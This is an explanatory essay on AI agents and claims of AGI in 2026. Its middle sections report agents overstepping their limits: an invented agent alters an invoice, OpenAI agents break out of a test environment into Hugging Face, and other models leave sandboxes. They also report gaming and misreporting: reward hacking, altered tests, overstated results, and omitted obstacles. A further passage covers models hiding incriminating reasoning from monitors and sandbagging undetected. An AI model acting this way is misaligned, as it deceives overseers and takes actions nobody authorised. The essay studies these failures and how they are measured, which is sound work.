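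Keeping memory outside a model's weights has reliability advantages that the comparison with people tends to obscure. A person can read a notes file, find the mistaken entry and delete it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory in AI agents, explains that no one can remove a fact from weights in that way, or easily trace a behaviour to the update that caused it. Goodhart says developers also rely on fixed weights to build trust: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." A model that kept learning could behave differently for different users. If a company ran 3,000 trials to establish a 99.9% success rate and the model then changed, the result would apply only to a version that no longer existed.

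For the accountant, a saved note that the financial year starts in April may be better than a model that has learned this. The note will work only if the harness gives it to the model for every question that depends on the financial year, even those that don't mention it.

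## Capable systems that go beyond their instructions

Suppose the accountant's chatbot becomes an agent with access to her firm's books. She asks it to prepare the quarterly accounts without changing any past entries. The totals differ by $40, so the agent alters an old invoice to make them match, which it had no authority to do. The agent remembered that the year starts in April, and its accounts balance, so better memory or arithmetic would not have prevented this.

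An agent that goes beyond its instructions has a fault in its propensity, what it tends to do, rather than in its capability. A system could match people on all ten faculties in the framework by Burnell and colleagues and still have this fault. Even a test of inhibition, the ability to suppress an unsuitable response, shows only whether a system can hold back, not whether it will when breaking a rule is the only way to finish a job.

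When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that a model can become very good at achieving a goal and still act against what a person intended, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

### How training can reward cheating

Reinforcement learning rewards an outcome the developer can measure, which is rarely the exact outcome the developer wants. In programming, developers often measure whether the agent's code passes automated tests. An agent can pass by fixing the bug, by writing code that gives the expected answers only for the tested inputs, or by altering the tests. The last two are reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

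Suppose an agent makes 16 attempts to fix a bug. Two fix it, two pass by altering the tests, and the rest fail. All four passing attempts earn one point, which is above the average of 0.25, so training reinforces the cheating as much as the repairs. If the developer's software detects the altered tests and gives those attempts nothing, the average falls to 0.125. The repairs are then 0.875 above the average and the cheating attempts 0.125 below it, so training discourages cheating.

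Greater capability can increase reward hacking, because an agent can be rewarded for altering the tests only if it discovers how to do so. But a more capable agent can also solve more tasks honestly, which leaves fewer on which cheating is the only way to score. Which effect is larger depends on the tasks and on how much cheating the developer catches. In one case, OpenAI found that the more capable GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in programming tasks.

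Cheating also makes capability harder to measure. In June 2026, METR gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust. Suppose that in 100 runs on tasks of one length, an agent succeeds honestly in 40, cheats in 20 and fails in 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator excludes the runs with cheating. The same results could therefore put the agent's 50% horizon below, above or at that length. For someone who needs the work done, cheating is a failure, so the lowest figure is the relevant one.

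### The Hugging Face breach and GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper Standart, says the agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and attributes the main role to a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test's scorer worked. This fits the account of reward hacking, since an agent trained to get high scores can use information about the scoring.

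Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. If so, the incident is better evidence of what the models tended to do than of what a customer would have experienced. But developers often have to turn off some safeguards to test what a model can do, so the tests themselves can be dangerous.

OpenAI then built a test based on the incident. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model exceeds its authorised scope. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope 48% of the time without additional safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't prove that Astra would never overstep. If a test had 100 cases, a model that overstepped 3% of the time would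 have about a 5% chance of a perfect result.

In late September, OpenAI announced that it had held back Astra's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, for a fault of the same kind. The company said the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Astra's perfect result didn't guarantee that the next version would do as well. Further training may have changed the model's tendencies, or OpenAI's other tests may have covered situations that the first one missed. OpenAI also briefly paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed after cutting off the models' internet access, which limits the damage a model can do but doesn't change its tendencies.

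Anthropic also had incidents in cybersecurity tests. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after those incidents.

### Evidence that overreach can be reduced

Developers have reduced many of these failures while making their models more capable. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment for running software safely. Most scenarios had no solution inside the sandbox, so a model that respected the boundary had to accept failure. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists how often each model used files or credentials from outside:

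| Model | Scenarios in which it went outside the sandbox (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1 |

Anthropic also considers Mythos 5.2 its best model at cybersecurity engineering, so a lack of skill can't explain its restraint.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports similar progress for GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its programming agent, Astra was flagged for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also less likely to lose data or make unauthorised transactions, and much harder to mislead with prompt injections. OpenAI credits changes throughout training, from the text used in the first stage to the way it graded behaviour in reinforcement learning. Without these changes, the same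 increase in capability might have had a different result.

Better understanding of intent may account for some of the gain, as OpenAI claims. Instructions always leave things out. A person who asks an agent to tidy a folder doesn't usually add that it should keep the tax records, and an agent that can infer this will do less damage. Misunderstanding a request is a failure of capability, and this is the best reason to expect general intelligence to reduce overreach. But better understanding doesn't help when an agent already understands a limit and ignores it. The accountant's agent didn't have to infer that it shouldn't change past entries, because she had told it not to.

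A model that oversteps less often can still cause more harm in total. *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes that model as both the company's best aligned and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Its rate of destructive actions was 0.8%, down from 25% two generations earlier. Both descriptions can be true because total harm also depends on how much work people give a model and how much damage it can do. If an agent oversteps a tenth as often per task as its predecessor but does 20 times as many tasks, the number of incidents doubles. Each incident may also be more serious if people trust the new agent with more important systems.

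### Models that recognise tests

The low rates for the newest models are less convincing because those models are better at recognising tests. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model did. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic acknowledges this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how much recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. The experiment used a honeypot, a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

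Across the benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next lowest. Nearly all of its cheating came from two environments, where it also misreported its work by claiming that its solutions used slightly different numbers from those in its code. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had a flawed scoring system but was not a honeypot. peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 exploits weak scoring and overstates its results about as much as Opus 5.5, and has improved mainly on tasks it can recognise as honeypots. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, so these findings are also relevant to the sandbox results.

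These experiments took only a couple of days. The model may behave well after the added sentence because it detects an observer, or because it takes the sentence as a hint that the person wants an honest attempt. A clear instruction not to use shortcuts might work equally well in real use if the model is responding to the hint, but it might not if the model is responding to an observer.

OpenAI's newest model raises the same problem. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by Mowshowitz, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. For example, an agent might complete a set of accounts without a bank statement it couldn't find, and not mention the gap. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests. Mowshowitz argues that because tests become more misleading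 as models improve, similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground on alignment. The scores alone can't establish that, but they are weaker evidence of good behaviour than the same scores from a model that couldn't recognise the tests.

Developers also monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but greater capability has made this check less effective. GPT-6 Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a test on purpose without being detected, it succeeded, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading this monitoring in some tests. This ability matters because monitoring has to catch models that try to evade it, but the findings come mainly from experiments in which OpenAI told the model to do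 so, and they don't show how likely it is to try without being told.

### A claimed proof that only narrow systems can be certified

Mathematical proof would avoid the problem of tests that a system can recognise. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that permanent proof of alignment is possible only for narrow systems. The paper is a preprint and reports no peer review.

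Its conclusion depends on strong definitions. A general system is one that can run any computation and modify itself without restriction. A system is safe only if it behaves acceptably on all of the infinitely many possible inputs. Certification means that an algorithm always finishes and gives the right verdict on any system it is given.

The argument rests on Henry Rice's 1953 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a checker could tell safe programs from unsafe ones, and that a program that never produces output counts as unsafe. For any program M, one could build a second program that first runs M and then, if M stops, behaves exactly like a program known to be safe. The second program is safe exactly when M stops, so the checker could be used to determine whether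 M stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

Gumbau Mezquita then applies Rice's theorem to self-modification, asking whether a program's next modification will change whether it is safe. He shows that no algorithm can decide this for every program if the modification rule makes at least one safe program unsafe and does not turn the program that never produces output from unsafe to safe. He concludes that no algorithm can take a system already known to be safe and decide whether its next version will also be safe. A system could then be permanently certified as safe only if its behaviour has stopped changing, and he calls such a system narrow.

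The last step has a gap, because the theorem covers all programs but the conclusion is only about those already known to be safe. The preprint's own example shows that this difference matters. It counts a program as "safe" if it answers every input, and after the modification a program can answer at most one. No modified program is safe, so an algorithm that always replies "safety will be lost" is right about every program that was safe before the modification.

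A weaker claim holds: for some modification rules, no algorithm can determine for every safe program whether its next version will also be safe. Suppose a program is safe if it outputs 0 when given 0, and each new version treats the input 0 as the old version treated the input 1. The new version is then safe only if the old one outputs 0 when given 1. Knowing that the old version is safe doesn't reveal that output, and no algorithm can determine it for every program.

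Even this concerns a checker for all possible systems, but a developer needs a proof for only one. For example, an agent might be free to rewrite all of its software except a small payment program that rejects any transfer above $100. The limit would hold however much the agent changed the rest. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply when a designer restricts modification, but he considers the restricted system less general. A more practical worry is that a proof of the limit would assume the agent can't tamper with the payment program, and the July agents broke out of an environment meant to contain them.

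The preprint also uses "narrow" in a sense far from the usual one. An LLM with fixed weights is narrow under this definition however many subjects it has mastered. Even an agent that adds to a notes file can count as unchanged, because it always responds in the same way to the same complete history of inputs. Definitions of AGI based on human abilities don't require a system to rewrite itself without limit, so a system could qualify as AGI under those definitions and still be "narrow" in the preprint's sense.

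Being narrow in this sense doesn't make a system easy to certify either. According to the preprint, an exhaustive check of one fixed, finite system is possible in principle but can take impossibly long. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 500,000 has about 10^2,500,000 possible full-length inputs. A certificate also guarantees only the property it covers, so a proof that MYCIN always followed its rules would not have made its advice on cholera any safer.

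The preprint argues that a second AGI could not solve the problem by supervising the first. A weaker supervisor would miss some violations, and an equally general one would itself need a supervisor. This means supervision can't be certain to catch every violation, but it can still be useful. If two monitors each catch 90% of violations and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. Monitors built from similar models would probably miss some of the same violations, so together they would miss more than 1%.

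### Proof and statistical assurance

Most industries rely on measured failure rates rather than proof that a product will never fail. A certificate covers every input, while statistical assurance gives a probable upper limit on how often a system fails in cases like those tested. Rice's theorem does not rule out measuring such a limit.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that a system could pass every test in the current set and still fail on everything outside it. In his example, each time the examiner adds a test, the system changes just enough to pass that one too. He does not claim that such a system is likely to arise by accident, or that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe. The example works only if the system's behaviour can depend on which tests the examiner will use. If the examiner draws 300 new cases at random from real work after the system is finished, a system that fails on 1% of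 that work has about a 5% chance of passing them all.

A model that recognises tests is a more realistic threat, because the calculation assumes that it behaves the same in the trial as at work. Suppose an agent oversteps its instructions in 1% of real jobs but only 0.01% of recognisable tests. It then has a 74% chance of passing 3,000 of those tests without a fault, which would normally support a claim of at least 99.9% reliability. Drawing the tests from real work makes them harder to recognise, and so does checking a random sample of completed jobs.

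Restricting what an agent can access helps even when nobody knows how it tends to behave. If the accountant had given her agent read-only access to past invoices, it would have had to bypass that restriction to change one.

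## Whether AGI already exists

In the autumn of 2026, several AI industry leaders said that AGI, or something beyond it, had arrived. Those who made the best-known claims gave no definition and cited no test that a system had passed, and they had a financial interest in the field.

### The claims and the interests behind them

In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig wrote that AGI had arrived, because LLMs could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. An essay in *Nature* argued in early 2026 that LLMs qualify as AGI. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that he thinks language is special because a model learning to predict the next word of any text has to pick up a lot of knowledge about whatever the text describes, so there is no fixed limit to what people can ask of it. This argument is about breadth, so it would still hold for a model that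 attempted every task and did most of them badly.

The autumn's claims began on 3 September at the launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted that people would one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and added, "it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

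The AGI Society, a research organisation with its own conference and journal, quotes a plainer version in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026): "For me personally, I do think we're there." It links the quote to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, but the words aren't in the transcript, where Brockman is more cautious. He says that the previous model, Astra or the next one will cross "most people's AGI threshold". He also says that what matters is whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs, either in its weights or in written notes. This is more a description than a definition, since it sets no standard for how well the system has to learn.

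OpenAI did not officially declare at the launch that it had built AGI, as *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) pointed out the next day. The company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the most intelligent and aligned in the world. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term". He thought it was "sort of" here, or at least close, but saw no significance in declaring it. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, agreed that AGI is a marketing term, but told Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* that OpenAI needs to "achieve" it to keep raising money. The company was preparing to go public.

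On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". He also wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and that another 400,000 would come into operation, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). Nvidia earns most of its money from such processors. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* adds that he had declared AGI's arrival before, and had called the term effectively meaningless shortly before this post.

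Elon Musk went further on 22 November and wrote that superintelligence had arrived. He was replying to a post about a new mathematical proof by an Anthropic researcher and Claude, but he named no model and offered no specific evidence, as El Cronista notes. Musk owns an AI company that competes with Anthropic, so he had little to gain from praising Claude, but his company benefits when investors expect great things of AI.

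A year earlier, in August 2025, the consultancy Forrester had defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building its own tools. Its report *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* finds that Astra clearly builds tools, since it wrote its own software libraries to play unfamiliar games, but that it learns only within one session and is weak at collaborating. Forrester concludes that Astra has reached the lowest of four stages of AGI. But that stage only requires a system to work effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", and many people would call such a system narrow AI.

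Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours, complaining that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific question by corporate fiat. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, made a similar objection to Brockman's claim. She told Information Age that a high score shows strong performance on that benchmark, but can't by itself show that a system belongs to a different category of intelligence.

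### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The best evidence for the claims came after most of them. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which equals the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for any number *s* greater than 1. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis states that wherever the function equals zero, apart from some well-understood cases, the real part of *s* is exactly 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how far the number of primes below *x* can differ from a standard estimate. If the hypothesis is true, the difference is never much larger than the square root of *x*. When *x* is a trillion,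 that is about a million, while the number of primes is more than 37 billion.

Alpöge released his proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later, two organisations that develop Lean and its main mathematical library certified that the statement and the proof were correct. They ran several independent checking programs, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. They also worked from an inert copy so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found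 no errors.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution, but it first requires a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Acceptance may depend on whether people can follow the argument, and Alpöge admits he doesn't yet understand all of it. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz. That is about 1,500 pages at 50 lines to a page.

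Claude's share of the achievement is harder to establish than the correctness of the proof. Alpöge and Claude worked together for about six weeks. Alpöge steered the search towards certain approaches, while Claude proposed and developed arguments. International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) describes one case in which Claude suggested how long to make a chain of operations in the argument, and Alpöge adopted the suggestion. He wrote that near the end "Claude far outpaced me". The checking programs confirm the proof, but the division of labour depends on the word of Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, when the company was about to sell shares to the public. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement also did not specify the version of Claude.

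Even on a cautious reading, an AI system contributed major steps to a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years, which makes it hard to argue that such systems only rearrange what they have read. Goertzel had told Musser in September that Astra lacked a creative spark and only did faster what he could do himself. He was talking about a different model, but the proof suggests that the leading systems can now do much more than that, at least in mathematics.

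### Why a proof checker does not help elsewhere

Claude makes mistakes in mathematics, as in other subjects, but the proof checker Lean removes most of the harm. If a model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts and the checker never accepts a wrong one, the user can keep the correct proof and discard the other 999 attempts, which waste only computing time. A human referee who mistakenly accepted 1% of the wrong proofs would accept about ten of them for every correct one.

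Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why one program can be trusted to check another in this case. A language model works by statistics, while Lean's checker applies only fixed rules of logic. The checker is small, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to occur in the others.

People still have to check that the code states the right problem and makes no hidden assumptions. If a mathematician meant to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but typed "two odd numbers", Lean would accept a proof of the second statement, which is trivially true. The certification of Alpöge's proof therefore had to cover the statement as well as the steps.

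Few other kinds of work can be checked this way. A program can confirm that a case cited in a legal brief exists, but it can't prove that the brief will persuade a judge. A diagnosis can follow logically from what a doctor knows and still be wrong, because the doctor may not have all the relevant facts about the patient. In these fields the checker is a person or another fallible model, so errors get through. The proof is therefore strong evidence of what Claude can do in mathematics with unlimited retries, but weak evidence of how often its first answer to a doctor would be right.

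### Several systems are not one general system

In September, within days of the statements by Brockman and Huang, OpenAI had announced a similar result, a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. This is the question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions, and it is also one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems. On 10 September the AGI Society said the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny.

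An unreleased model more capable than Astra produced the argument, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. Many people still took the announcement as support for the claims about Astra. The AGI Society warns that abilities spread across several AI systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra.

The same problem affects the wider argument that AGI exists. If one system matches people on eight abilities out of ten and another matches them on a different eight, the two may cover all ten together, although neither does alone. Claude's proof, the unreleased model's work on fluids and Astra's scores on unfamiliar games come from different systems, and the proof also involved an expert. Showing that one system is general requires giving that system all the tests.

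A company could also combine several models in one product that sends each task to the best model for it. Burnell and colleagues would test such a product as a whole, and it could qualify as AGI even if no single model did. But the part that assigns the tasks would also have to work, and adding up the models' separate results would not test that.

### The tests people have proposed

The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers have suggested since 1950. No test is generally accepted. In Alan Turing's imitation game, a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. In the Lovelace test, it has to create something that its designers cannot explain. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to go into an unfamiliar home and make coffee. In the robot student test, it has to earn a university degree, and in computer scientist Nils Nilsson's employment test,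 it has to do jobs that people do for pay.

For the imitation game and the Lovelace test, the comparison lists only evidence from earlier GPT models. It also acknowledges that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions. Its evidence for Astra is mainly ARC-AGI-3 and the scores that OpenAI published. These cover a wide range of work on a computer, but they don't show whether Astra could pass the test of making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, which it has never attempted.

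Marcus judged Astra by ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had drawn up for a bet about the state of AI at the end of 2027. They agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. The table lists the tasks and the evidence available by late November 2026.

| Task | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film and summarise it without inventing anything | Open |
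| Read a new novel and answer questions about plot and motives | Open |
| Write short biographies without invented facts | Doubtful, since leading models still state falsehoods on hard factual questions |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Partly shown by ARC-AGI-3, whose games are small |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Open, though a legal software company praised Astra's work |
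| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Open |
| Write prize-winning books with little or no human help | Not shown |
| Write prize-winning screenplays with little or no human help | Not shown |
| Make Nobel-level discoveries with little or no human help | The Riemann proof comes closest, but a mathematician steered the work |
| Turn any published proof into a form a computer can check | Partly shown by the work on Navier–Stokes |

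In September, Marcus thought Astra met one or two of the ten, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). AI has since improved at mathematics, but not obviously at writing. In late November, Mowshowitz still called AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing, though some of the users he quotes praised Gemini 4 Neon's prose.

Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. The objection is fair for the books, the screenplays and the discoveries, which hardly any person could manage. A system that did all seven of the other tasks would still fall one short of the required eight. Marcus also helped to write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which sets a much lower standard because it requires the abilities of a well-educated adult. His list is more useful as a testable forecast than as a definition of human-level intelligence.

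### Paid work, office software and laundry

Tests of real work bear more directly on OpenAI's definition, which refers to economically valuable work. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, gave agents real freelance projects in fields such as product design, game development and data analysis. A panel of 40 judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the results. The best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.8% (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*).

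Those results are more than a year old, and AI systems have improved so much on other long tasks that the 2.5% is weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do. The index is still a good example of a demanding standard. A client who orders an animated product video pays only for a finished one, so an agent that does nine-tenths of the job well but delivers a corrupted file earns nothing.

Astra's scores at its launch were far higher on some tests of professional skill than on others. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary software. It reported 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, two other agent tests. The percentages alone do not show whether Astra is better or worse than people, because a competent office worker might score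 above or below 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0.

In people, mental abilities tend to go together, which is why an intelligence test can predict how someone will do at school or work. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* explains that AI systems' abilities don't go together in the same way. If a person solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems, an employer could assume that they would also learn to use a spreadsheet. If an AI system got the same score, the employer would have to test each ability separately.

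The gap is widest in physical work. On 25 November Artificial Analysis published a benchmark in which nine models controlled a simulated humanoid robot on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself before it faced new room layouts and lighting. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100 and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, released less than three months earlier, scored 46.1. All nine models steered the robot around a warehouse without touching the packages, and the best one could play a toy piano. But none got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they placed five dishes in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher.

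The robot's hands and control software may account for part of this failure. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, Astra stood three bottles upright in five attempts out of ten. After researchers changed the control software but kept the same model, it succeeded in all ten, and its median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Walsh had said in September that he was sure there were trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. Laundry seems to be one of them for now, but many definitions of AGI leave out physical skills.

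### Mollick's trials of Claude Fable 5.2

In his newsletter, *One Useful Thing*, entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick counted a system as AGI if it could do most intellectual work on a computer as well as most human experts. He then gave Claude Fable 5.2, to which he had early access, a series of hard assignments from different fields.

Some went very well. He asked Fable to turn a small USB keyboard with a few lit keys, a knob and a joystick into a games console. As far as he could tell, no public instructions for this existed. Fable studied the code of the keyboard's two control apps to learn how to light the keys and detect movements of the knob and joystick, then wrote six playable games at the first attempt.

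Mollick also told Fable to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed by the plan if a team of MBA students had handed it in. Fable estimated a 20% to 40% chance of success. Mollick stopped the trial before Fable could sell anything because he feared that customers would pay for a poor product. The trial therefore tested whether Fable could plan a business rather than run one.

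The failures were mostly of taste. In 1941 the poet W. H. Auden taught a notoriously hard literature course with 6,000 pages of reading, and Mollick asked Fable for an enjoyable version. Fable researched the course, wrote about each of the 35 major works and had other agents check its claims against the sources. Mollick and other AI systems found no major errors. But the first version was a dreary fifteen-week website with tests, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. Fable also explained the rhythm and wording of poems with great confidence, without considering what Auden had written about them. It noticed none of these faults by itself, though it fixed each one in minutes once Mollick complained.

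A research project went wrong in a similar way. Fable chose a question about the cost of registering a company, found the data and wrote a paper. It estimated that registrations rose about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick thought the design was ahead of what he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. But the paper was 182 pages long, because Fable answered every criticism from its reviewing agents with a new analysis and never cut anything.

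Mollick concluded that Fable is "almost" AGI, which he calls "Jagged AGI", and that its weaknesses are no longer simple errors or inventions. His own account includes one lapse that has little to do with taste. He had asked Fable to preregister the study, which means publicly recording its hypothesis and methods before seeing the results. Fable kept the plans inside the project and wrote some of them after earlier results had come in. This could mislead a reader who trusted the paper's account of its methods.

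These are one person's trials, with no group of human experts doing the same assignments for comparison, and nobody has fully checked the research paper. But they bear on the hope that a general system would find and repair its own mistakes. Other agents critiqued both of Fable's large projects and caught factual errors, but they did not detect that the course was boring or the paper too long. Checking a claim against a source is a well-defined task, while judging whether a reader will enjoy something requires a sense of the reader that both Fable and its critics apparently lacked.

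### How much of the dispute is about words

In early 2026, before Astra existed, the AI writer Benjamin Todd went through the main definitions of AGI in *Do we already have AGI?* and found that systems at the time met none of them. He listed several things that AI did worse than almost anyone, including organising a builder over several weeks, resisting a swindler and finishing a children's Pokémon game. Some of these gaps have probably narrowed or closed since. Todd also rejected the common reply that the intelligence is already there and only needs better software around it. He argued that if nobody has built that software, AGI does not yet exist.

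The table shows how a range of AGI definitions apply to the evidence as of late November 2026. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and restated this definition when it declined to call Astra AGI.

| Definition | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended range of tasks without direct training (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | LLMs since 2023 | Met |
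| Lowest stage of AGI (Forrester) | Astra builds tools and learns within a session, but collaborates poorly | Met, narrowly, in Forrester's view |
| As good as most experts at most computer tasks (Mollick) | Fable 5.2 lacks taste and self-criticism | Not met, but close |
| Better than people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Uneven scores on computer work; robots fail at simple chores | Not met |
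| Any human skill, learned as efficiently (ARC Prize) | Near-perfect scores on small games; no laundry loaded after five practice runs | Not met |
| Full marks on ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | GPT-5 scored 57%; leading models still invent facts | Not met |
| Eight of ten listed tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | One or two, in Marcus's estimate of September | Not met |
| Percentile profile against a sample of adults (Burnell and colleagues) | The published profiles are hypothetical | Untested |

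Agüera y Arcas and Joscha Bach disagree about whether AGI exists, though both accept that LLMs are broad and learn inefficiently. Agüera y Arcas thinks it exists because LLMs can attempt almost anything. Bach thinks it doesn't because a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. Since they agree on these points about LLMs, no experiment could settle their disagreement.

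Other disagreements are about facts. Marcus expects Astra's skill at small games to carry over poorly to open-ended problems, and anyone who disagrees can test that without using the word AGI. By letting Fable continue, Mollick could have found out whether it could run the business it designed. Brockman's claim is the hardest to test because he spread it over three models and left the definition to each user.

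The choice of word can still influence what people do. Forrester and Todd both want people to take AI more seriously, but they disagree about whether to call current systems AGI. Forrester urges companies to write "competent AGI" on the whiteboard instead of "frontier model", hoping the new label will make them change their plans. Todd wants to keep the term "AGI" for systems that could do almost everything a person can, which he thinks could speed up economic growth enormously or take power away from humans. He fears that if people hear AGI is already here and see that life is much the same, they will stop preparing for those changes.

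## How near AGI is, by forecast and by trend

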